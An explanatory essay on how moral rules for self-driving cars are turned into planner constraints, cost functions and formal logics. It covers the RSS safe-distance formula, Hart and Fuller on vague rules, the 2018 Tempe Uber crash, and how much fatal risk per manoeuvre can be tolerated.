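# Moral codes for self-driving cars: which rules must be programmed and which choices seem self-evident

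## What a self-driving car decides, and what a moral code for it would contain

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. A moral code for such a car is a set of prohibitions, duties and permissions to govern what it does. Most of a human driver's moral code is unwritten. No driving manual includes a rule against running down people at a bus stop, because drivers already know this from their upbringing. Software has no upbringing, so its makers have to decide which parts of the code to write down, in what form, and which parts can go unstated.

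Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026, with London and Tokyo to follow, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Claire Yubin Oh reported in Sherwood News in March 2026 that, by the company's own count, it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. State data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September. Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi service, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

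### From sensors to a trajectory

Driving software repeatedly senses, predicts and plans. It turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. That list is never complete, because sensors have limited range and precision, some objects hide others, and the street changes while the computer processes the readings (Roff, 2018, *The folly of trolleys*).

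The software then estimates what each moving object may do over the next few seconds, which is harder than recognising the object. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that a system may classify a pedestrian correctly and still have no good way to tell whether she is about to step into the road. The car also cannot assume the worst of everyone. Goodall gives the example of a driver who comes up fast behind a stopped queue and swerves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until the swerve, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. A car that took evasive action every time it saw something like this would do so many times a day and would itself be a danger.

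The planner is the part of the software that chooses the car's next movements. It chooses between trajectories, a trajectory being a path with a speed at every point, and all the actions it can consider at a given moment make up its option set. Suppose the car is on a two-way street behind a slow cyclist, and a van is coming the other way. The planner might have four trajectories in front of it:

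- stay behind the cyclist to the end of the street;
- squeeze past at once without leaving the lane;
- pull out over the centre line and pass before the van arrives;
- wait for the van to go by, then pull out and pass.

A real planner would compare far more than four plans, most of them small variations on these. It picks one, the car follows it for a fraction of a second, and the planner starts again with new readings. According to Sacra, a company that researches private firms, a Waymo car updates its map of its surroundings ten times a second. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car travels a little over 80 centimetres between updates. If the planner keeps the same pace, it makes about sixty choices during a six-second wait for a van, and it can change the plan at any of them because the cyclist has wobbled or a door has opened.

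Roff expected such cars to use a "partially observed Markov decision process". The car's sensors never fully reveal the true state of the street, so its software keeps a "belief", which is a probability for each possible state. It then follows a policy, which assigns an action to each belief. Every action brings a reward or a penalty. The best policy has the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finding that policy exactly takes too much computing for a problem as large as a city street, so engineers approximate it, and Roff notes that an approximation does not guarantee the best action.

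Goodall argues that any activity which transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics, and overtaking does that. Squeezing past puts the risk on the cyclist. Pulling out at once moves some of it to the people in the van and in the car. Staying behind delays the passenger a little. Public argument has mostly concerned a much rarer situation, the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Roff objects that this is one choice with certain outcomes, whereas a car makes a long series of choices with uncertain ones. Goodall, who defends the study of ethics for cars, agrees that the two differ and concludes that the trolley problem is simpler.

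### Prohibitions, duties and permissions

A prohibition is something the car must not do, a duty is something it must do, and a permission is something it may do or leave undone without wrong. Duties can be reworded as prohibitions and vice versa, since a duty to stop at a red light is a prohibition on failing to stop. The difference still matters in practice. A car that never leaves its garage obeys every prohibition on hurting people, but it would fail a duty to take an injured passenger to hospital.

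A duty to prevent harm can require much more of a robot than a ban on causing it. The first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The philosopher James Moor observes in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that the clause about inaction could oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. People don't want self-driving cars to do that, so a code for cars will consist largely of prohibitions, with a few narrow duties such as stopping after a crash.

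Most permissions exist only because no rule forbids the action. When the rules don't cover some odd course of action, a person will usually ask whether it is decent. A planner doesn't make that check unless somebody has built it in. It can choose any available action that no rule excludes, and it will choose the one that scores best.

### Three ways to put a norm into a car

Engineers can give a car a norm as a hard constraint, as a term in a cost function, or through training examples.

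A hard constraint rules out every option that violates it, whatever the benefit. With the constraint "Never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare", a car would reject squeezing past before comparing its remaining options. Hard constraints are appealing because no gain in speed or comfort can override them, but a computer applies them literally. Goodall borrows a case from the philosopher Patrick Lin in which a branch lies across the lane, nothing is coming, and any reasonable driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it. A car with a hard constraint against crossing that line waits until someone clears the branch.

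A cost function is a formula that scores each option by adding up its weighted drawbacks; the lowest score wins. For the street with the cyclist, a very crude one might be

cost = w × (chance of hitting someone) + 1 × (seconds of delay) + 2 (if the car crosses the centre line)

where w is the weight on harm. The figures below are invented, and the risks are far higher than any operator would accept, but they show how the arithmetic works.

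| Trajectory | Chance of hitting someone | Delay | Cost if w = 100,000 | Cost if w = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 in 100,000 | 20 s | 21 | 20.1 |
| Squeeze past | 30 in 100,000 | none | 30 | 3 |
| Pull out at once | 20 in 100,000 | none | 22 | 4 |
| Wait, then pull out | 2 in 100,000 | 6 s | 10 | 8.2 |

With the larger weight on harm, the car waits for the van and then passes. With a tenth of that weight, it squeezes past the cyclist, although the rules are the same and the formula still penalises harm far more than anything else on the list. Adding the 1.5-metre constraint stops the car from squeezing past, but with the smaller weight it now pulls out in front of the van, because the constraint protects only the cyclist. Much of such a car's morality depends on numbers that a passenger or a regulator is unlikely to see.

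The choice of what to count matters as much as the weights. Goodall considers a car that minimises the expected cost of damage. If it had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would hit the one wearing a helmet, who is less likely to suffer an expensive brain injury, so wearing a helmet would make a rider more likely to be hit.

Engineers can train software to follow a norm without writing the norm out. They show the software many examples of driving, or let it practise and reward it for good results, and adjust it until it behaves as they want. Driving software trained this way is a learned driver. The Straits Times describes Tesla's system as a single neural network that the company trained on video of human driving, and Sacra reports that Waymo's planning models learned from more than 20 million driverless trips as well as simulated ones. The software can learn a norm such as keeping clear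 of cyclists from the examples, since most drivers in them keep clear.

Even when a car's software is trained, someone still has to decide what good driving is. Roff stresses that if software learns from rewards, somebody must specify in advance what earns one. Such software also learns by making mistakes. She cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. That method is unacceptable with cars and pedestrians, except in a simulator.

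The three methods are easy to combine. A learned driving model can generate trajectories, a cost function can rank them, and a few hard constraints can rule out the worst. Goodall expects some mixture to be necessary and cites radiation protection as a precedent. Its principles include seeking the best overall balance of benefit and exposure, as a cost function would, and capping the dose any individual may receive, as a hard constraint would.

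### Where present cars stand

*The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) divides machines into four kinds of ethical agent, a classification that writers on the subject still use. Ethical impact agents, the lowest kind, are machines whose operation has good or bad consequences, intended or not. Even a watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents are safe by design, and Moor's examples are the cash machine that pays out the right amount, the autopilot, and the aircraft warning that sounds when the ground is near. Explicit ethical agents identify the morally relevant facts of a situation, apply general principles to them, and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do the same and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do.

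*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that comes close to the explicit kind. Its software holds a ranked list of abstract principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property. Other components label each possible action with the principles it would breach, and the software then selects the least unethical action by that ranking. The program handles the principles as objects, so an engineer could see which ones determined the choice.

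A planner like the one in the cyclist example contains only a distance, a probability and some weights. People did the moral thinking earlier, when they chose the numbers, and the car applies the result much as the cash machine applies a withdrawal limit. Present cars are therefore mainly implicit ethical agents.

The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is not sharp, though. A cost function weighs harm against other considerations in situations that engineers did not individually foresee, which is part of what Moor asks of an explicit agent. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree". He also counts a machine as explicit if it merely acts as if it had general principles, so a learned driving system might qualify on its behaviour alone, with no principle written into it.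 That standard seems too loose for anyone who has to inspect the car, because a car that has learned the wrong principle could still behave well on the streets where it has been tested. Moor regarded explicit ethical robots as futuristic when he wrote, but he thought that settling for implicit ones was "to be content with too little".

### Three norms and two questions

Almost any adult would accept without discussion that it is wrong to kill, to assault, or to siphon fuel from another car instead of refuelling. These three norms require very different work from a programmer.

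The ban on killing doesn't specify how much risk of a death is too much, so the programmer has to decide. A passenger car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry eight, according to Goodall's figures, and nobody can predict for certain what everyone nearby will do in that time. A car that refused every trajectory with some chance of a death could therefore never drive.

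The difficulty with assault is that it depends on what other people are thinking. If a car creeps towards a man standing in its way, he may reasonably take the movement as a threat even if the car never touches him. Whether it is a threat depends partly on what he expects and on the movement's purpose, and no sensor measures either directly.

Siphoning fuel is a different case, because no present car can do it. A planner chooses among movements of the car, and a driverless taxi has no hose or arm to hold one. No one needs to write a rule against siphoning, but only as long as it is not among the planner's options.

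Anyone writing a moral code for a car therefore has to work out which rules it must contain. They also have to work out why some choices seem to need no rule, and whether that impression comes from morality or only from the machine's limits. Philosophers call a claim "self-evident" if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it, so a choice that seems obvious is not necessarily self-evident in this sense.

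Charisi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a problem called Cake or Death, in which a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. They consider the problem trivial as moral philosophy. But a machine has only the common sense that someone has managed to give it, and they write that deciding which obvious judgments it must have is "not a trivial problem".

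## How a sentence becomes a rule that a computer can apply

A self-driving car's planning software cannot directly apply even a simple rule like "Do not hit the car in front." Somebody must first define "the car in front" in terms the software can use. The rule must also change what the car does several seconds before a possible collision, because when two cars are a metre apart at speed, there may be no trajectory left that avoids one.

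### From words to tests

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe how to turn German motorway rules into formulas. They split each rule into a premise, which states when it applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must do. If a rule has no premise, they write "always". They add any exceptions to the premise as conditions that must be false. Then they break both parts into predicates, which are tests that a computer can evaluate as true or false.

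A sentence in German law is a better starting point than the bare ban on hitting. It requires a driver, as a rule, to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The premise is "always", and the conclusion needs two predicates, "that vehicle is the next one ahead" and "the gap to it is safe".

Each predicate then has to connect to sensor data. "Ahead" is hard to define on a curve, where the object straight in front of the bonnet may be a van parked on the verge, while the car that matters is off to one side. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore measure positions along the lane, so that the car round the bend still counts as ahead. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

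They also found exceptions to the plain sentence. Two cars may be crawling up a hill when the front one slows and rolls backwards into the other. Or the front car may be standing still and suddenly reverse fast into a parking space. In both cases the rear car's bonnet meets the front car's boot, but most people would not blame the rear driver. Their model therefore stops treating the cars as "front" and "rear" when they are moving towards each other, and requires both to brake.

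That leaves the word "safe", which needs a threshold.

### The safe-distance formula

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the name Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave their model. They present it as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

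and if the result is negative, the safe gap is zero. The symbols have these meanings:

- d is the distance in metres from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second;
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the response time, the seconds that pass before the rear car starts to brake;
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time;
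- b_min is the gentlest braking the rear car will do once it has responded;
- b_max is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The formula assumes that the front car brakes as hard as b_max allows while the rear car, not yet aware of this, is speeding up. The rear car then brakes, but only at b_min. The first three terms add up how far the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term subtracts how far the front car travels. Comparing the stopping points is enough because, once the front car is slower, the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

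Two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b_min and b_max are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. During the response time the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and about 0.4 metres more because it is accelerating. It is then doing 21.5 metres per second and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

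Nothing in the English sentence fixes any of those four assumptions, and the answer moves a long way when one of them changes.

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 62.6 m |
| Rear car sure to brake at 6 m/s² or harder | 23.9 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car may stop dead | 68.2 m |
| Slippery road, both braking figures halved | 75.9 m |

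Read literally, the German sentence appears to require the 68 metres, since it mentions a vehicle that suddenly stops. German rules for automated vehicles are more lenient. In slides about a draft standard, the engineering association IEEE (2022) quotes a provision that allows an automated vehicle to assume that the one ahead brakes at no more than 10 metres per second squared. This gives 48 metres, 20 fewer than the literal reading of the traffic law.

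Mobileye's page on the model, *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, compares the formula with the two-second rule that human drivers learn. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 40 metres in two seconds, which is close to the first figure in the table. But with the same assumptions, the formula gives 16 metres at 10 metres per second, where the two-second rule gives 20, and 83 metres at 30 metres per second, where the rule gives 60. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, and the two-second rule doesn't account for this.

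A safe gap can become unsafe through nobody's fault, for example when another car pulls in, so RSS includes a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never runs into the car ahead. They show that no crash can happen while the gap is safe, and that once it becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a crash until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

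The proof holds only if the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max. The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake, so the rule has to use a value chosen beforehand. A very high b_max would cover nearly every car, but according to the paper, the follower would then have to treat everything ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. The paper concludes that regulators should set these values, because they determine what any driver, human or robot, may assume about other people. The question of how much danger the chosen values may leave falls under the ban on killing.

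### Testing the rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought test mileage could never be enough. They estimated that human driving results in about one death per million hours and argued that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that level of safety through test driving alone would take a billion hours, or roughly 30 billion miles, and changing a single line of the planning code would mean starting again.

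A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and so can the program written from it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses both problems for the car-following part of RSS. It restates the model in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, and proves that no collisions occur. It then generates Python code from the verified model in a way that carries the proof over to the code. In simulation, the researchers could compare the cars' behaviour with the model and trace any counterexample back to it.

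Another kind of test checks whether the formula matches what people understand by the rule. Esterle and colleagues ran their formulas over recordings of ordinary drivers merging in Germany and China. They reasoned that if people broke a rule nearly all the time, the formula was probably wrong, and they did find errors in their predicates this way. Using the corrected predicates, they found that drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8 per cent of the time in the German recordings and about 4 per cent in the Chinese ones. Roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

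Those figures don't show whether the drivers were careless or the formula was strict. Esterle and colleagues found far more violations than an earlier study of the same rule. They attribute the difference to including a reaction time, set at one second, which meant that many drivers who would otherwise have counted as lawful were classified as violators.

### RSS and IEEE 2846 in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use RSS, and it remains Mobileye's stated approach. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) uses it to assess cars that hand part of their computing to outside machines. The Mobileye page also lists a Chinese industry standard based on RSS. Researchers now complain most often about the model's fixed numbers. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews work showing that grip and braking power vary so much between conditions that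 values chosen at design time are either unsafe or needlessly cautious. RSS allows different values for wet or icy roads, but the car then needs a way to detect the road's condition.

IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, is broader and less specific than RSS. It lists, scenario by scenario, the assumptions about other road users that any such safety model must consider. For a car following another vehicle, the model must consider a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead will brake. The 2022 slides show that limit as a symbol without a value. A companion review of published measurements shows how hard it would be to choose such values. For pedestrians, it reports average speeds of about 1.5 metres per second at one crosswalk and a maximum of 12.4 for someone running across an intersection, roughly the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters. If a car had to allow for everyone on the pavement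 running that fast, it would have to drive extremely slowly.

According to a status report by IEEE (2026), the working group published IEEE 3321, guidance on applying the standard, in April 2025. An amendment, IEEE 2846a, covers more scenarios and road users. The approved draft was available to buy in May 2026, and the formal version was due that summer. IEEE's *WG*, the group's web page, still listed the amendment as pending at the end of July. Eight companies have a vote, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia but not Mobileye. The same page states that the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and that following it does not guarantee safety.

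### Temporal logic: always, until, within

A distance formula applies to a single instant, but many traffic rules concern the order of events. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. In this notation, □ means "always", ◇ means "at some point", U means "until", ⇒ means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

German law forbids a driver who is being overtaken to speed up. Esterle and colleagues write this as

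□ (right ∧ near ⇒ ¬accelerating)

which reads: always, if the car is to the right of another and near it, then the car is not accelerating. For their test, "near" meant closer than 3 metres and "accelerating" meant gaining more than 0.5 metres per second every second. A computer can check that against any trajectory. It would also pass a driver who gained 0.4 metres per second every second, although after ten seconds he would be going 14 kilometres an hour faster and the overtaking car would be stranded in the outer lane.

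The basic notation has no clock. It can state that the car brakes at some point, but not that it does so within half a second. *TR2MTL* (2024), which presents a system for translating traffic rules with a language model, chooses metric temporal logic for this reason, since it attaches a duration to each operator. In that notation a first attempt at the proper response might be

□ (unsafe ⇒ ◇≤0.5 braking)

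or: always, if the gap is unsafe, the car brakes at some point within 0.5 seconds. This looks right. But a car that dabbed its brakes for an instant twice a second would satisfy it all the way into the boot of the car ahead. The repair uses "until":

□ (unsafe ⇒ ◇≤0.5 (braking U (safe ∨ stopped)))

Now the car must begin braking within half a second and keep braking until the gap is safe or (∨) it has stopped. Even this version lets a stopped car creep forward in short hops, braking to a halt after each one, which is why RSS has a separate ban on setting off. No human learner would think of either trick, but someone who writes the rule for a machine has to, because a planner that searches for the lowest cost may find such a trajectory without anyone intending it.

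Temporal logic has no notion of wrongdoing. If the car breaks the rule, the formula is false, and in the plain version it is equally false whether a gap is one centimetre or twenty metres too short. Esterle and colleagues point to signal temporal logic as a remedy because it yields a number for how far a rule is kept or broken, but that number still doesn't oblige the car to correct the shortfall.

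### Deontic logic: obligatory and forbidden

Deontic logic is a notation for duties. O(p) means that p is obligatory, F(p) that p is forbidden, and P(p) that p is permitted. F(p) is another way of writing O(¬p). Two rules from the UK Highway Code about bad weather could look like this:

visibility seriously reduced ⇒ O(headlights on)

¬(visibility seriously reduced) ⇒ F(fog lights on)

Suppose the car is driving through fog with its headlights off. The first statement is still true, because the obligation holds whether or not the car meets it. A program can compare what the car is obliged to do with what it is doing, conclude that the car is breaking the rule, and act on that conclusion.

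*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies deontic logic to RSS. In its interpretation, RSS creates an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. The logic makes it possible to work out what follows from those duties taken together, which the RSS equations alone do not. But the formula O(¬aggressive) doesn't define "aggressive", so a car would still need the distances from the RSS equations.

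Standard deontic logic also has no way to represent time, and it handles badly the duties that arise after something has gone wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about this in 1963, which can be restated for a car. The car ought not to hit anything. It ought to be the case that if it hits nothing, it drives on. If it does hit something, it ought to stop. It has hit something. The first two statements imply that the car ought to drive on, and the last two that it ought to stop. The instructions are clear in English, but in the standard logic they contradict each other. Later systems avoid this by attaching times or conditions to each duty, which makes the rules harder to write and check.

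The usual symbols also have only one strength of "ought", whereas the Highway Code uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for advice. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, label each action to keep this distinction. They went through all 307 rules of the Code by hand and produced 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language. They left out rules that make no sense for a machine, such as the advice against wearing tinted glasses when visibility is poor. In fog, their program outputs that headlights must be on and fog lights should be, but the car makes the final decision.

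Their fog rule depends on a predicate called visibilitySeriouslyReduced. The Code explains that phrase as "generally when you cannot see for more than 100 metres". The program leaves out both the 100 metres and the "generally", and takes the predicate as an input from the car. The logic is exact, but whoever builds the car still has to decide when visibility counts as seriously reduced.

### No vehicles in the park

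Lawyers studied this difficulty long before anyone programmed a car. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, first in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) and again in *The Concept of Law* (1961). An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, but it is unclear whether the rule also covers a bicycle, roller skates, or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a surrounding area of doubt, a feature of rules he called "open texture". He thought it was unavoidable because people who write rules cannot foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, those who banned vehicles to keep the park quiet never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in a toy car. Hart added that if the world had a limited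 number of features and we knew them all, we could settle every case in advance and apply rules mechanically.

Lon Fuller replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the core of a rule depends on its purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it's unclear whether the rule against vehicles in the park applies to it. On Fuller's account, easy cases are easy because everyone already knows roughly what the rule is for.

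Fuller's truck is more troubling for a programmer than Hart's roller skates, because a doubtful case like the skates may at least produce a low confidence score. An image classifier might rate a child's toy car as 40 per cent likely to be a vehicle, and the software could then slow down or ask for help. The classifier would correctly identify the memorial truck as a truck with high confidence, so the software would have no sign that the rule no longer served its purpose.

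If a rule bans hitting the car in front, it is unclear whether touching bumpers at walking pace in a tight parking space counts as a hit. Now suppose a car has stalled on a level crossing, a train is coming, and the driver behind pushes it clear. He has certainly driven into the car in front, but hardly anyone would think he had broken the rule in a way that matters. A planner with a hard constraint against contact would leave the car on the rails. Someone could write an exception, but it would need predicates for "stalled", "level crossing" and "train coming", and it would cover only this situation.

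Hart's side of the argument has some force here too, because most following distances on most roads are clear cases. If applying a rule always required working out its purpose, the rule would guide nobody, and a planner that chooses ten times a second has no time to do that.

### What a judge can leave until later

A court can leave a vague word undefined until a case depends on it. German law allows a driver to overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle, but gives no figure. In 2009 a higher regional court set the minimum difference at 10 kilometres an hour in a case about a truck, and did not have to address passenger cars. Esterle and colleagues used the same figure for cars because their formula could not return an answer without a number. Another German rule depends on whether traffic is dense. They found no official figure for dense traffic that a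 self-driving car could use, so for their test they chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes the same difference in timing. A human driver decides how to crash while it is happening, whereas an automated car follows logic that somebody wrote months or years before. He also gives an example of how such logic fails when its author relies on common sense to interpret it. Taken literally, a rule against letting any human come to harm would forbid sudden braking to avoid a crash, because the braking could give the passengers whiplash.

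Before the car leaves the factory, its programmers have to choose a value for every threshold and a definition for every predicate. They also have to choose what the program does when the sensor data doesn't show whether a predicate is true. This choice is easy to overlook. A judge who can't establish the facts can apply the burden of proof, but a program follows a default that its programmers may have set without thinking of it as a decision.

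The contrast with courts has limits. Software makers can revise a threshold after an accident and send the new value to every car overnight, which is faster than any appeal. Programmers can also avoid doubtful cases where extra caution does little harm. If nobody is sure whether visibility of 110 metres counts as seriously reduced, the car can turn its headlights on at 200. That doesn't work everywhere, since a car that leaves enormous gaps holds up traffic and confuses the people behind it. Judges can wait for a case before they clarify the duty of care, but by then someone has usually been hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that society's idea of being careful is fluid and that courts clarify it gradually, but their formula needs four numbers now.

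### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software did in the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

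The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and, later, "bicycle". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. The software used these labels to predict where she would go. It treated an "other" object as stationary, and it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly failed to account for her steady movement across the road.

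With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The board found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator to watch the road while she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of operators.

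The car was travelling at almost exactly the speed in the worked example, and was about 110 metres away at first detection. On that example's assumptions, a car braking gently needs 68 metres to stop for something stationary, so this one had room to stop. A rule against hitting people would not have helped, because the software had not recognised a person to apply it to. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) makes the same point about RSS, that if the car fails to detect the vehicle ahead, nothing can guarantee that it will obey the rule against hitting that vehicle.

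The predicate missing in Tempe was an ordinary one. People cross roads wherever it suits them, and the programmers of the Uber car presumably knew that, but they still tied crossing to crosswalks. Even the 2022 slides on IEEE 2846 describe the pedestrian in their main crossing scenario as in or near a crosswalk zone, or entering a crosswalk, though they allow for one who crosses against the signal.

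A cruder test, such as "something is moving towards the car's path", might have protected Herzberg better, because the software wouldn't have had to decide whether a woman with a bicycle was a pedestrian or a cyclist. But drifting plastic bags and people who walk to the kerb and stop would also meet that test, so a car that relied on it would brake for many things that were never going to be in its way. Uber had added its one-second delay to prevent that kind of braking.

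## Do not kill: a ban that must leave room for risk

Nobody at Uber meant Elaine Herzberg to die, but the operator and the company had been so careless that most people would not call her death plain bad luck. Both law and ordinary morality place such a death somewhere between murder and misfortune. A programmer who wants to write "do not kill" has to find out how many of these distinctions a planner can handle.

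### Four ways to be responsible for a death

A driver who runs down his enemy kills on purpose, because he wants the death itself or something it will bring him, such as an inheritance. An ambulance driver who speeds through a town wants only to reach her patient, but she knows that her speed makes a fatal crash a little more likely. If one happens, the death is a side effect that she foresaw as possible. Someone who kills a cyclist while reading a text message does so through carelessness, because he should have foreseen the crash but didn't. A driver who passes an injured man on an empty road without stopping lets him die, although she did nothing to hurt him.

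Planners handle foreseen side effects best, because a cost function can multiply the chance of a bad outcome by its weight. Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) reproduces an example from a Google patent, in which a car is waiting behind a lorry that blocks its view of the traffic light and could move into the left lane to see better. The patent gives being hit by an oncoming vehicle a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, which makes a risk of 2. Interfering with a planned right turn has a magnitude of only 50 but is certain if the car changes lanes, so its risk is 50. With these illustrative figures, the disrupted turn counts 25 times as much as the chance of the crash.

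Purpose is much harder to represent. A trajectory's total score doesn't show whether hitting someone helped the car reach its goal or was a side effect of taking the quickest route. No engineer would reward a death, so a car is unlikely to kill for its own sake. It is easier to imagine a car using one collision to prevent another.

A planner can follow standards of care, such as a safe following distance or a moderate speed in fog, but it cannot detect that its own risk estimates were made carelessly. In Tempe the software repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path, so any planner relying on those predictions would have calculated a low risk and kept driving. The people who designed and supervised the system were the ones who could have taken more care.

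To represent letting someone die, a planner would have to predict what happens to people if the car does nothing, including in collisions that don't involve the car. Even some planners built with ethics in mind leave this out. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates the risk of a collision between the car and each other road user but ignores the risk of those others hitting one another, because it assumes the car's movements don't affect that risk.

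### Why the limit cannot be zero

Suppose a programmer writes the ban as a hard constraint that rejects every trajectory with any chance of killing someone. To apply it, the planner must forecast where everybody will be. The planner in Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, forecasts each road user's position as a normal distribution, or bell curve, over the surface of the road. The curve is very low far from its centre but never reaches zero, so a pedestrian on the opposite pavement always has some tiny probability of being in front of the car two seconds from now.

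Every trajectory fails such a test. Even stopping in the lane fails, because a lorry may hit the car from behind. With no permitted option left, the car does whatever its programmers chose as a fallback. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that driving involves some residual risk of collision, and they call the alternative the "freezing robot problem", a term from robotics.

A programmer could instead treat very small probabilities as zero. But then somebody has to decide what counts as very small, and the ban applies only above that threshold.

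### One in a million, ten million times a day

A rule that allows each manoeuvre a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone can still permit many deaths. Suppose a company runs 10,000 cars, each car makes 1,000 manoeuvres a day, and every manoeuvre carries exactly the permitted risk. The fleet makes ten million manoeuvres a day, so the company should expect its cars to kill ten people a day, or 3,650 a year, without any car breaking the rule.

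American drivers do far better than that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated 1.20 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2024, and 1.06 in the first half of 2025. The comparison below assumes that each car in the imaginary fleet covers 200 miles a day.

| Risk of a death in each manoeuvre | Expected deaths per year | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3,650 | 500 |
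| 1 in 100 million | 37 | 5 |
| 1 in 420 million | 9 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 420 billion | 1 in about 115 years | 0.0012 |

To match human drivers, the company needs a limit of about one in 420 million. The last row shows the limit for cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, the standard Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought the public would expect.

The arithmetic assumes that every manoeuvre uses up the whole allowance. Most would carry much less risk, and the cost function should discourage a car from approaching the limit without good reason. If it ignored risk below the limit, the car would take any permitted risk that saved a second. How strongly it discourages risk depends on the weights. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing a prevented death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. At those values, saving one passenger ten seconds is worth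 about four cents, which justifies a risk of death no greater than one in 250 million. A car with these weights would therefore reject most one-in-a-million manoeuvres even though the limit permitted them.

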